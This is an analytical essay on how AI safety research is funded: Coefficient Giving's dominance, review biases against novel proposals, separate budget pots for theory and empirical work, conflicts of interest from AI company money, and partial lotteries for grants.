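The funder in the example is large compared with a donor who has $5 million, but Coefficient Giving expects to spend ten times as much as that funder. Manifund's figures imply that Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the listed funders' AI safety money in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026. These shares are rough because some money is counted twice and several of the 2026 figures are targets. They also exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety research. Still, a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down has few other places to ask for several million dollars, and other researchers may choose their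 topics with its staff in mind.

Its 2026 change to its approval rules could make it more open to unusual work. Suppose the lead investigator likes a strange proposal and each further approver independently has a 70% chance of agreeing. The proposal has a 34% chance of approval if three more people must agree, and a 70% chance if only one must. Bad proposals also get through more easily. The benefit for unusual work depends on approvers thinking differently from one another, because if they all share one outlook, a proposal that doesn't fit it will fail however few must approve it.

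The shortage of grantmakers probably limits the range of work that gets funded more than the approval rules do. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams, so $1 billion a year comes to about $23 million each. In spring 2026 the organisation told job candidates that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when a post went unfilled, that money usually stayed unspent for another year. One sceptic replied that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary recommenders place millions after a month or two of work.

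Coefficient Giving answered that an organisation it admires may still lack money because the organisation wants other backers, because its next project falls short of the funder's standard, or because the funder's staff have no time to review it again so soon after the last grant. Coefficient Giving also wanted its new staff to spend much of their time planning projects and recruiting people to lead them, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

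Busy staff have good reason to prefer large grants to people they already know, because a $100,000 grant to an unknown theorist may take as long to investigate as a $10 million grant to a familiar laboratory. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. It has handed one programme of smaller grants for career changers to the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Funders can also delegate budgets so that small projects do not wait in the same queue as large ones.

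Critics also complain that AI safety funders rarely score proposals against written criteria. One critic, whose policy group closed after several funders rejected it, wrote in 2025 that applicants could not tell what standard they had failed to meet. He wanted funders to award points for specific achievements and to explain in writing whenever they overrode the total. One grantmaker objected that applicants would chase the points, for example by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. Another grantmaker had suggested counting "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe, but later decided such estimates were too difficult.

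The critic was writing about policy work, where a funder can at least count meetings and laws. Alignment researchers have no agreed measure of progress, so a points system would probably favour experiments, which produce more things to count. But a funder can publish its criteria and tell applicants which ones they failed to meet without combining the results into a score.

The same critic looked up the staff of five large funders and found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Another writer argues that, with money now plentiful, funders' biggest mistakes will be failing to recognise that whole kinds of research are worth funding.

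Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked the chief executive, Alexander Berger, whether he minded that many philanthropists find Coefficient Giving's causes weird. Berger said weirdness has a drawback, but philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but lack the backing of most voters or a market. He added that many of his staff come from outside effective altruism. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving similarly says it wants to grow without losing its willingness to back neglected and sometimes weird topics.

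These replies mostly concern which causes the organisation supports. A funder can back a cause most people find strange and still have a narrow view of the research within it. The grant to Resolution is better evidence against the charge, because it was the organisation's largest AI safety grant and went to theorists. It also shows how much one funder's choice can matter, since it created one of the best-funded theory groups in the field.

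In 2023, when money was scarce, researchers argued about whether to seek it from governments. One theorist said he would rather have no funding than public funding. He argued that typical researchers, not the best ones, set a field's standards, and that politicians can't tell good alignment research from bad. Public money would therefore fill the field with weak work and make it hard for good researchers to find each other. He thought cancer research can tolerate weak work because clinical trials eventually show which drugs are effective, but alignment has no equivalent. His opponents pointed to France, where many permanent state-funded posts have helped produce outstanding mathematicians. They also doubted that private grantmakers looked closely at technical details.

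The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, because mathematicians can check a proof without asking whether it describes a real system. The theorist's argument supports a small group of private funders only if they understand the research better than a government would, so it gives little support to a funder whose staff have no time to read the proposals closely.

New donors will reduce Coefficient Giving's dominance only if they make their own decisions. Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other AI safety funders and is expanding that service. If the new donors all follow its advice, the field will have more funders but hardly any more independent opinions. The funder in the example can add more variety by choosing some advisers who don't also advise Coefficient Giving.

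### Why fields that are hard to judge attract applicants

Researchers also respond to the rules for dividing money. When a public funder divides money among fields in proportion to applications, every field has the same success rate, and fields that are hard to judge can gain at the expense of others. Adda and Ottaviani explain why in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*.

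In the model, researchers know how good their own projects are, and applying takes time. Reviewers see each project's merit with some random error, or "noise", and fund the projects that look best. A researcher applies if the chance of winning is at least the effort of applying divided by the benefit of a grant. For example, if a grant is worth 20 times the effort of applying, anyone with at least a 5% chance will apply.

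When there is little noise in evaluation, researchers with weak projects don't apply because they know they would lose. With more noise, the result depends less on merit, so more of them apply. If the field's budget is fixed, the extra applications lower its success rate, which limits how many people apply. But if every field must have the same success rate, the extra applications bring the field more money, which attracts still more applicants. That money comes from other fields, because the total budget has not grown.

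If reviewers never made mistakes and researchers all knew their rank, a funder that promised to fund a fixed share of applications would receive none. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and the funder promises to fund 30% of applications. The bottom 70 know they will lose, so they don't apply. The funder would then fund only nine of the remaining 30, so the other 21 drop out as well, and so on until nobody applies. Adda and Ottaviani call this the paradox of relative evaluation. A fixed budget prevents it, because the amount available doesn't shrink as people drop out.

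Funders still have a reason to use equal success rates, because comparing raw scores across fields would let reviewers win more money for their own field by scoring generously. In 1988, the US National Institutes of Health began ranking each proposal against others from the same panel to stop this.

Adda and Ottaviani tested the model on a 2014 reform at the European Research Council. The council had divided money by applications within each of three broad domains, and after the reform it did so across all of them. Funding for the social sciences and humanities then rose by 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20%. Adda and Ottaviani measured noise using reviewers' grades from the Research Council of Norway, which were noisier in the social and applied sciences. A field with noise one standard deviation higher gained about 0.4 standard deviations in both applications and budget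 share.

The test covers one reform and uses a measure of noise from another funder, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Noisy fields may also differ in other ways, such as having fewer alternative sources of money. But the applications moved in the direction the model predicts.

### Separate pots and relabelled projects

If 160 empirical researchers and 40 theorists applied and the funder accepted the same share of each group, theory would get $20 million of the budget. If reviewers found theory harder to judge and 60 more theorists applied as a result, theory would get $38 million, even though nobody's opinion of it had changed.

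Theory is probably the noisier agenda at the proposal stage, because reviewers have to judge a proof that nobody has written yet, while an experimenter can often show results from a smaller trial. This isn't certain, though. In the expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues, opinions about reverse-engineering networks, an empirical area, were among the most divided.

A single competition for all the money would create the opposite bias. Suppose there are two agendas, one experimental and one theoretical. In each, half the proposals would do 10 points of good and half would do 2, but reviewers can tell good from bad only among the experiments. They score good experiments 10, bad ones 2 and every theory proposal 6. If each agenda has 100 proposals and there is money for 50, every grant goes to an experiment. In Adda and Ottaviani's model, too, the field that reviewers judge more accurately gets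 most of a shared budget. These scores are reasonable for a single proposal, but they don't account for diminishing returns.

If the funder reserves $71 million for experiments and $29 million for theory, neither bias can change the totals. Noise still affects who applies and how well reviewers choose, but an agenda gains no money by attracting more applications, so its supporters have less reason to keep evaluation noisy. In the model, a field's representatives can attract applicants by making evaluation noisier, for example by choosing weaker reviewers, although they end up with worse projects.

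Fixed pots have a weakness too, because applicants may relabel their projects. Suppose a researcher wants to train two models to debate and see whether a judge can catch the dishonest one. The project could count as empirical, because it involves experiments on existing models, or as foundational, because it tests an assumption in the theory of debate. If 15% of applicants to the empirical pot get funded, compared with 30% for the foundational pot, the researcher will naturally call it foundational.

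The projects that move may also be the weaker ones. In Adda and Ottaviani's model, when candidates could choose between two fields with the same standards, the less able preferred the noisier field, where evaluation errors gave them a better chance. Relabelling could therefore fill the theory budget with mediocre experiments. If $6 million of the $29 million went to such projects, the funder would be spending 77% of its money on experiments and 23% on theory.

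The simplest remedy is to use one application form and let staff assign each project to a pot after reading it. They can ask what finding would count as success, since a project that ends with a measurement of today's models is empirical no matter how much mathematics its proposal contains. At the end of the year, the funder can classify its grants again by the work researchers actually did. But it shouldn't discourage every change applicants make to qualify, because a theorist who adds a cheap test of an assumption has probably improved the project.

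Much of this matters less when funders find grantees themselves, as Coefficient Giving usually does, or when applying takes almost no effort. The model relies on weak candidates deciding that an application isn't worth the effort. American astronomers and psychologists spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal in a survey that Adda and Ottaviani cite, whereas BlueDot Impact's form for grants of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, according to Manifund. A $1 million round on the new platform grantmaking.ai attracted 581 applications and funded 33 projects. AI makes proposals even easier to write, and Coefficient Giving already filters out apparently AI-generated submissions to its programme for new founders. When applying is this easy, funders can't count on weak candidates to stay away, so reviewers must do more of the sorting.

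### Money with an interest attached

Some other funders, such as the OpenAI Foundation, profit from the companies whose systems alignment researchers study. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division support the Alignment Project. Manifund reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing power "valued at $250 million" to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Anthropic has now listed its shares. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. The Next Web points out that the money comes from the same few companies whether founders, employees or the companies themselves give it.

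A company can gain from alignment research in ways the public doesn't. Training for honesty makes its product more reliable, while a proof that its main safety method will fail could drive customers away. Company money may therefore favour the empirical agenda, even if no one intends it to. The funder in the example should also consider displacement, since a grant for honesty training may pay for work that a company would have done anyway. But the companies' contributions to the Alignment Project help to pay for theory, and UK AISI's reviewers choose the projects. Keeping the companies out of project selection is a useful safeguard, provided that they also cannot stop publication.

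Foundations may have a financial stake too. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of AI safety organisations, claims that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic shares. He argues that groups it funds, including the evaluator METR, can't judge Anthropic independently because they depend on its success. The $7 billion figure is his own. A financial interest does not show that anyone changed a finding because of it, but it is a reason for funders to disclose what they own. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less personal stake than others in the rivalry between AI companies.

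Under a policy adopted in October 2026, Coefficient Giving will normally donate any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the shares will normally be donated immediately. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will then have a financial interest in those companies, which should keep Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy credibly independent. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

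The policy addresses a real conflict of interest, because a funder that owned part of a safety company might steer other grantees towards that company's products. But it applies only by default, and only to shares from new investments. It would not cover any Anthropic shares that Good Ventures already holds, or the wealth of donors who may give through Coefficient Giving later.

The Astralis Foundation has a stricter rule and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It still hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026 from more than a dozen donors, so such a rule is compatible with a large budget. But if every funder adopted it, the field would lose much of the new money it expects.

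Even impartial funders pose another risk if their wealth comes from the same source. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, with the caveat that the chance might be higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash might force several funders to cut their grants at once. A group could then lose most of its income as quickly with four backers as with one.

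Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because alignment money would be worth less if AI slowed down. That is plausible for urgent work on the next generation of models, but slower progress would also give theorists more time to finish. The foundational agenda might then become more promising just as its funding disappeared, so a funder that wants to support theory through a crash should keep part of its reserves in assets that don't depend on AI companies.

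## Reviewing proposals without penalising novelty

Fixed pots protect both agendas' budgets, but someone still has to choose projects within each pot. Suppose the funder's staff ask outside experts to review proposals for the $70 million that the advisers do not control. Scientists often complain that such reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas. If the reviewers do, the funder could give theory its full share and still pay mostly for small extensions of existing proofs.

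### Whether reviewers mark down novel proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment they ran at an American medical school. They collected 150 short research proposals on hormone-related disease and asked each of 142 researchers to score 15 of them, chosen at random, from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Applicants and reviewers did not know one another's names. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and they measured its novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that no published paper had combined before.

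Other things being equal, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The penalty applied mainly to the most novel fifth. Among more ordinary proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

That estimate is less reliable than the experiment's design suggests, because nobody can assign novelty at random. It depends on adjusting for the topic, the applicant's publication record and details such as the number of figures. Without adjustment, the gap was only 0.25 points, small enough to be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues give good reasons for adjusting, but they accept that highly novel proposals may really be worth less on average.

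A second result is firmer, because Boudreau and colleagues did assign reviewers at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research, with a gap of about one point between the most distant reviewer and the closest. They were no harsher when a close proposal was also novel, which counts against the suspicion that they were holding back rivals. The researchers think specialists notice more flaws. If only the closest specialist had scored each proposal, the average proposal would have moved about 32 places in the ranking of 150.

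In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied risk, which they distinguish from novelty. They checked whether researchers won renewals after 103,164 grant periods funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015. About 45% of these periods led to a renewal. They judged each project's risk from the papers it had produced so far.

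| Sign of risk in the papers | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest |
|---|---|
| Best and worst papers far apart in citations | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Later papers cite the work but not what it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Topics new to the researcher | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics absent from other funded proposals in the field | 4.0 points lower |

These are correlations, and they rest on the assumption that projects that began as risky stayed risky. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that novelty raised the chance of renewal by about as much as risk lowered it. They measured novelty by how recently a project's keyword pairs had first appeared. They give the bacterial theory of ulcers as an example of a novel idea that was not very risky, because it was simple to test. Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria himself and developed gastritis.

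The two studies seem to disagree about novelty, but their reviewers had different information. Reviewers at the medical school saw only an idea, while NIH reviewers deciding on a renewal could see several years of results. A novel idea that has already produced papers is much less risky to fund. If that explains the difference, reviewers are most likely to penalise novelty in first-time proposals, which most alignment proposals probably are.

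Other researchers have studied applicants instead of proposals. The European Research Council began in 2007 with a mandate to fund risky, pioneering work, but Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, found that the council was less likely to fund applicants who had published highly novel papers, meaning papers that cited journals nobody had cited together before. The penalty held even among applicants with excellent records and was strongest for those early in their careers and those outside the top institutions. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, found a similar pattern in a Swiss programme, where novel scientists applied more often but received lower ratings and fewer grants. Both results are indirect evidence of how reviewers treat novel proposals, since a researcher who has published novel work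 may submit an ordinary proposal.

A study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark suggests that the penalty may arise when reviewers meet. Reviewers there score proposals alone before a panel discusses them. According to Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Feliciani and colleagues (2026) compared ten years of proposals and found that novel and conventional ones received similar individual scores. But after the panel meeting, a novel proposal was 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than a conventional one with the same average score and budget in the same call. Since the average success rate was 21.4%, this gap is a relative reduction of 7–9% in a proposal's chances.

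*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible explanation. In two experiments, 369 reviewers scored 97 medical proposals, saw other reviewers' scores that were randomly set higher or lower than their own, and could then change their scores. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Their written comments showed that lower scores led them to look for more weaknesses.

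Lane and colleagues did not measure novelty. Their result explains the Danish one only if reviewers disagree more about novel proposals, so that enthusiasts more often meet a critic. Boudreau and colleagues checked this plausible assumption and found that scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than those for other proposals.

### When a low score is deserved

A proposal to model AI debate on the courtship of birds would combine keywords that nobody has combined before, and it might well deserve a low score. Studies of published papers also give reviewers some grounds for caution. Franzoni and Veugelers report that novel papers are more likely than others to become highly cited, but also more likely to receive few or no citations. The most-cited papers tend to be largely conventional with a small unusual element. Researchers who move far from their earlier work have less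 impact on average, so NIH reviewers may have been partly right to be wary of those who changed topic.

Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some extra scrutiny of risky work may be justified, but they argue that NIH reviewers apply too much. The penalty for risk was generally larger for new researchers and in more novel areas, where reviewers have the least reason to trust their doubts. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones also led to more citations in patents, which would be consistent with reviewers holding them to a higher standard. This second argument is weaker because it compares all the risky grants with all the safe ones, and a few great successes could raise the risky average even if reviewers had treated borderline cases equally. The result also reversed on one of the four measures after an adjustment for earlier productivity.

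Expert reviewers know something about which projects will succeed. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that the NIH's review scores predicted what funded projects achieved, though a later reanalysis showed that the scores predicted this only weakly near the funding line. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj summarise both papers in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (2024), their study of 16,636 individual reviews at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. They found that scores in general were a poor predictor of later publications and citations, but that scores from reviewers whose own research closely matched the proposal were a good one. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on decisions, but their scores were no more accurate.

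The same specialists were usually right when they gave a proposal a bad score, but they greatly overestimated many of the proposals they liked. In the medical school's experiment, too, specialists were good at finding flaws. A funder should therefore keep specialists on its panels, take their objections seriously and discount their enthusiasm. It can correct for harshness by comparing each score with the reviewer's usual score, if each reviewer reads enough proposals.

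Citations are a doubtful measure of success for an alignment funder. Novel papers take longer to collect them, and the funder wants methods that work on future systems. Whether a method will do so may have little to do with how often researchers cite the paper. The studies show that specialists can predict academic success, and the funder has to hope that the same knowledge helps them judge alignment research.

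### What the funder can change

Many review forms ask for one overall score, which mixes the chance of success with the value of succeeding. Suppose a reviewer thinks a project has a 5% chance of a breakthrough. Franzoni and Veugelers, drawing on work by Franzoni and Paula Stephan, explain that the reviewer will probably give it a low score, and the funder then can't distinguish it from a project almost certain to achieve a little. Rewarding novelty on the same scale doesn't help. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Guidelines for committee members* describe the best applications as having "exceptional quality and novelty", which leaves reviewers no way to record that an idea is probably wrong but would matter a great deal if it were right.

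To avoid penalising novelty, funders should ask reviewers to estimate a project's chance of success separately from its value if it succeeds. The value scale should have no upper limit, because on a scale from 1 to 10, a project worth fifty times as much as another can score at most ten times as high.

Reviewers also weigh feasibility heavily. Franzoni and Veugelers report that reviewers give a proposal's methods roughly twice as much weight as its potential impact. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of success and a value of 40 out of 100, and another has a 50% chance and a value of 90. If reviewers mark feasibility and value out of ten and count feasibility twice, the first project averages 7.3 and the second 6.3. Multiplying chance by value puts the second ahead, by 45 to 36. The funder should therefore use feasibility once, as a probability, and ask separately whether the team is competent.

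Review guidelines should define "feasible". *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes a 2004 study of panels in the humanities and social sciences by Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard. The panels' guidelines didn't define criteria such as feasibility or specify how much weight to give each one, and few of the reviewers seemed to know or care what the guidelines contained. In alignment, "feasible" could mean that a theorist can finish the proof or that a developer could use the result in training, and a reviewer might think a proposal meets only one of these definitions.

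Panels that seek agreement can reject a proposal that a minority of reviewers rates highly. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 9 and three give it 5, for an average of 6.6. If discussion lowers the two high scores by two points each and raises the other three by half a point each, the average falls to 6.1, and the proposal drops behind one that all five reviewers gave 6.5. The funder can prevent this by collecting scores before the meeting and ranking proposals on those. Reviewers can use the meeting to settle questions of fact, and anyone who changes a score should name the fact that changed it. Golden tickets, which let a single reviewer choose a proposal to fund, remove the need for agreement.

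Demands for preliminary results favour work that is already partly done. The NIH has created four programmes that fund risky research without requiring such results, but they account for only about 0.15% of the money it gives to outside researchers, and about 5% of applicants succeed. Theorists usually can't offer preliminary data. The funder could instead accept a proof of a simple special case, or a description of the cheapest test that would show the idea is wrong. Applicants who have neither may still deserve a small grant to produce one.

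Overworked reviewers tend to look up the applicant's publication record instead of studying the idea, which hurts people whose work is too new to have many citations. Members of the European Research Council's panels for early-career grants read more than 100 proposals each per call, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders are short of time too. The Swiss National Science Foundation now asks for a short narrative and a few selected results instead of a full list of publications, though nobody yet knows whether this helps. Hiding applicants' names is not enough, since Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers penalised novelty even in anonymous proposals. A funder's staff could also reject the plainly unsuitable proposals first, so that reviewers have fewer to read.

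### A scoring form for alignment proposals

The following form applies these remedies, with sample answers for two invented theory projects that would each cost $1 million. One would extend an existing proof about debate, and the other would work on the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater wins with an argument too complex for anyone to check.

| Question for the reviewer | Extending the proof | Obfuscated arguments |
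|---|---|---|
| What will people know if it works? | That a guarantee covers more kinds of question | How a judge can reject a false argument nobody can untangle |
| Can this team do the work? | Yes | Yes |
| How likely is the project to do what it proposes? | 70% | 5% |
| If it does, how far will the agenda's chance of success rise, assuming its premise is true? | 0.2 points | 4 points |
| What is the most serious flaw? | The new questions may not matter in practice | Nobody has found a good solution so far |
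| What is the cheapest test that could show it is failing? | The simplest new kind of question | A trial with human debaters |
| How well do you know this subject? | I publish on it | I follow it |

Multiplying the third answer by the fourth gives 0.14 points for the proof and 0.2 for the riskier project, so the riskier project ranks higher. If the form had asked for a single score out of ten, a reviewer might easily have given the proof a 7 and the riskier project a 4.

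Reviewers should assume that an agenda's premise is true, because the funder already accounted for doubts about it when setting the agenda's share of the money. A reviewer who marks down a theory proposal because they think the agenda is hopeless counts those doubts a second time. Marking down every theory proposal by the same proportion wouldn't change their ranking, but staff might conclude that none was good enough and leave the money unspent.

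The form can't make estimates of small probabilities reliable. If the true chance of solving obfuscated arguments is 3% instead of 5%, the expected gain falls to 0.12 points and the proof should win. Few people can tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance, and an enthusiast could write 20%. But the separate answers show where reviewers disagree. If one reviewer writes 1% and another 15%, the staff can ask both about the same step in the argument. If they agree on the chance but not on the value, more discussion of the proof won't help.

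Franzoni and Veugelers point out that most remedies of this kind still need testing. The funder could test the form cheaply in its first year by sending 50 proposals to two groups of reviewers, one using the form and the other giving a single score. If the two rankings hardly differ, the extra questions are not worth the reviewers' time.

### How far the evidence applies to alignment

Panels award only a small part of the money for alignment research, since staff at the largest funders mostly seek out grantees themselves. The results on panel meetings apply best to open calls such as the Alignment Project. They may also apply to the stage of the S-process where recommenders discuss applications and adjust their curves. If criticism lowers recommenders' valuations more than praise raises them, a project could lose its only champion before the software calculates the allocations.

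Funders can be cautious about novel research even without a review panel. Between 1990 and 2006, staff at the US National Science Foundation could give small grants for exploratory research without outside review. An evaluation cited by Franzoni and Veugelers found that the programme was highly successful at producing transformative science, yet staff used only a small percentage of the money available. An alignment grantmaker with a large budget and little time may be just as cautious, and there would be no review scores to reveal it.

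It is also unclear what "novel" means in alignment. Most machine-learning researchers find a theorem about idealised debaters strange and probes familiar. Someone who has worked on agent foundations for ten years may find the theorem routine and a good experiment on deception new. Medical studies can measure a proposal's novelty by comparing its keywords with millions of indexed papers, but alignment research is too young and too scattered across blogs and preprints for that. Bonus points for novelty would therefore mostly go to whichever agenda the reviewers knew least about.

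None of the studies above covered alignment proposals, so any claim about which agendas reviewers would penalise is an inference from other fields. Reviewers who run experiments on current models would probably be hardest on theory, because they are used to seeing preliminary results and may judge feasibility by whether a developer could use the work soon. Theorists would probably mark experiments down most, because they doubt that findings on present models will carry over. For example, they might give a proposal for a deception probe full marks for feasibility and almost none for value.

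Specialists may also score proposals in their own field more harshly. If debate theorists reviewed the debate proposals and generalists reviewed everything else, the debate proposals could score about a point lower out of ten even if they were just as good. Separate pots protect theory as a whole from this, but debate would still lose out to other kinds of theory within theory's $29 million.

The bias could run the other way in such a small field. Many alignment researchers know each other and would recognise a colleague's proposal even without a name on it. In a study of the NIH, where reviewers knew who had applied, Li found that proposals citing members of the panel were more likely to win. But the panel's decisions on those proposals also tracked research quality more closely, so reviewers seem to favour familiar work but also know more about it.

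A mixed group of reviewers is therefore safer than a group from either camp. The staff could send each proposal to two specialists in its agenda, who would fill in the whole form, and one researcher from the other agenda, who would answer only the questions about flaws and tests. The outsider may notice an assumption that everyone working on the agenda has stopped questioning. The form's other questions would be left to the specialists because the funder has already accounted for outsiders' doubts about the premise in setting each agenda's share of the money.

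A penalty as small as the one at the Novo Nordisk Foundation would not move much money directly. If highly novel projects would otherwise receive a fifth of the $19 million that the staff allocate to theory, or $3.8 million, an 8% penalty would cost them about $300,000. That is far less than theory would gain or lose if the funder revised its view of how quickly returns diminish.

The indirect harm could be larger, because applicants learn from rejection. Veugelers and colleagues found that early-career researchers whom the European Research Council turned down later did less work that was highly novel. They cautiously suggest that these researchers had learned that novelty is not rewarded. The funder would never see the proposals that such people decided not to write. If it published the form before the call opened, applicants would at least know that a 5% chance of solving a hard problem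 can beat a 70% chance of solving an easy one.

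## Choosing among close proposals: lotteries, golden tickets and credit for disagreement

Many proposals will get nearly the same score, however carefully reviewers fill in the form. The funding line, the score at which the money runs out, usually falls among these proposals, so small chance differences in the reviews decide which ones get grants. The funder can follow the ranking, draw lots, let single reviewers overrule the panel, or give extra credit to proposals that reviewers disagree about.

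Evidence from other funders shows that rankings are uncertain near the funding cutoff. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian study that simulated sending 2,705 applications to different sets of reviewers. Of the 620 applications that had won grants, 59% would have lost in some simulations, and only 9% of all applications won in every simulation. An American heart institute once used extra money to fund 165 projects below its usual cutoff. These projects received about as many citations per dollar as 458 projects above it, although the comparison wasn't precise enough to prove the two groups equal.

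### The case for drawing lots

A partial lottery screens proposals by review and then draws some of the winners at random. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) report in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that supporters, including Fang and Casadevall (2016), argue that it makes decisions near the funding cutoff less arbitrary, encourages risky research and limits the effect of reviewers' prejudices. The outcome of a draw is itself arbitrary, but equally good proposals get equal chances, whereas a ranking may favour the same kinds of applicant every year.

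Gross and Bergstrom (2019) studied another benefit of lotteries, that applicants waste less effort. Suppose 100 researchers compete for ten grants and each spends an extra week polishing a proposal. The ranking barely changes, and the field loses about two years of work. If the funder instead draws winners at random from all proposals above a threshold, applicants gain nothing by polishing a proposal that already clears it. The drawback is that they also gain nothing by turning a good project into an excellent one.

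### What the trials measured

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots since 2013 for exploratory grants of NZ$150,000, or about US$87,000. Reviewers judge whether the research could be transformative and whether it is exploratory but viable. A proposal enters the draw if most reviewers answer yes to both questions, according to DORA, a campaign to reform research assessment. More than a dozen funders have now used or tested some kind of draw (冯, 2026, *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局*).

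*They Wanted Research Funding, So They Entered the Lottery* reports a survey of applicants to that scheme, in which 63% of the 126 respondents favoured the draw and a quarter opposed it. Only four in ten wanted partial lotteries for more traditional grants, such as those for drug trials. The researchers had contacted 325 people, so most applicants' opinions are unknown.

The Swiss National Science Foundation, which distributes about $1 billion a year, uses lotteries more sparingly. Since 2022, its panels have been able to draw lots among proposals they can't tell apart, or reject them all, according to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026).

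The largest published changes in who applies come from the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, which began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the applicant pool grew by about 70%. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. The share of awards going to independent researchers and universities outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85% to 87%.

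Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships to check whether the draw caused the increase. They estimate that about 500 more people applied each year. More applications are not necessarily an improvement, because weak candidates have more reason to apply when luck plays a larger part. About 60% of applicants have passed the quality check in every round since the draw began, so they don't seem to be getting weaker, but they could still be weaker than the people who applied before 2022.

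Losing a draw may also be easier to accept, though the evidence is anecdotal. The academy's chief executive said that unsuccessful applicants felt more comfortable telling their universities that they had passed the quality test and been unlucky, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

Lotteries don't always save much time. In Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders* (2021), research leaders who had pioneered them called the savings "negligible". Panels can stop arguing over near-ties, but reviewers still have to read every proposal. The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education avoided this by holding the draw first and letting only the winners submit full applications. 虎嗅网 reports that the cost of review fell by about 68% and that women's share of awards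 rose from 38% to about 47%. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) also reports that women's chances improved by almost a quarter. However, the foundation never reads most of the ideas, including some of the best.

None of these results shows that lotteries produce better research. The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to collect outcomes from grants that last up to two years.

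The closest thing to evidence about outcomes comes from the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which pays for risky research. A jury picks the fundable proposals without knowing who wrote them, and a draw decides which of those get funded. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis that compared the programme with the fund's ordinary grants. Success in the programme depended less on applicants' past citations and more on signs of novelty, and citations to the resulting papers varied more. About a quarter of the programme's grant-holders said their projects had failed to meet their original aims.

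Vingre attributes part of the change in what gets funded to the draw. But the programme also hides names, gives small grants of €50,000 to €175,000 and tells applicants that failure is acceptable, so it is hard to know how much the draw contributed. A wider spread of results is good only if the best projects make up for the extra failures.

### Three ways to hold the draw

The simplest design is a uniform draw above a threshold, which the British Academy and the New Zealand council use. Reviewers assess every proposal, the funder rejects those below a minimum standard, and the rest have an equal chance of being funded. If the funder can pay for a third of the proposals that pass, even the best one has a two-in-three chance of going unfunded.

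The Swiss method uses a lottery only for proposals near the funding line. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes the steps.

1. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality, allowing for differences between reviewers, and puts an interval of plausible values around each estimate.
2. The funder ranks the estimates. If it can afford three grants, the third-highest estimate becomes a provisional funding line.
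3. It funds every proposal whose whole interval is above the line and rejects every proposal whose whole interval is below it.
4. It draws the remaining winners, with equal chances, from the proposals whose intervals contain the line.

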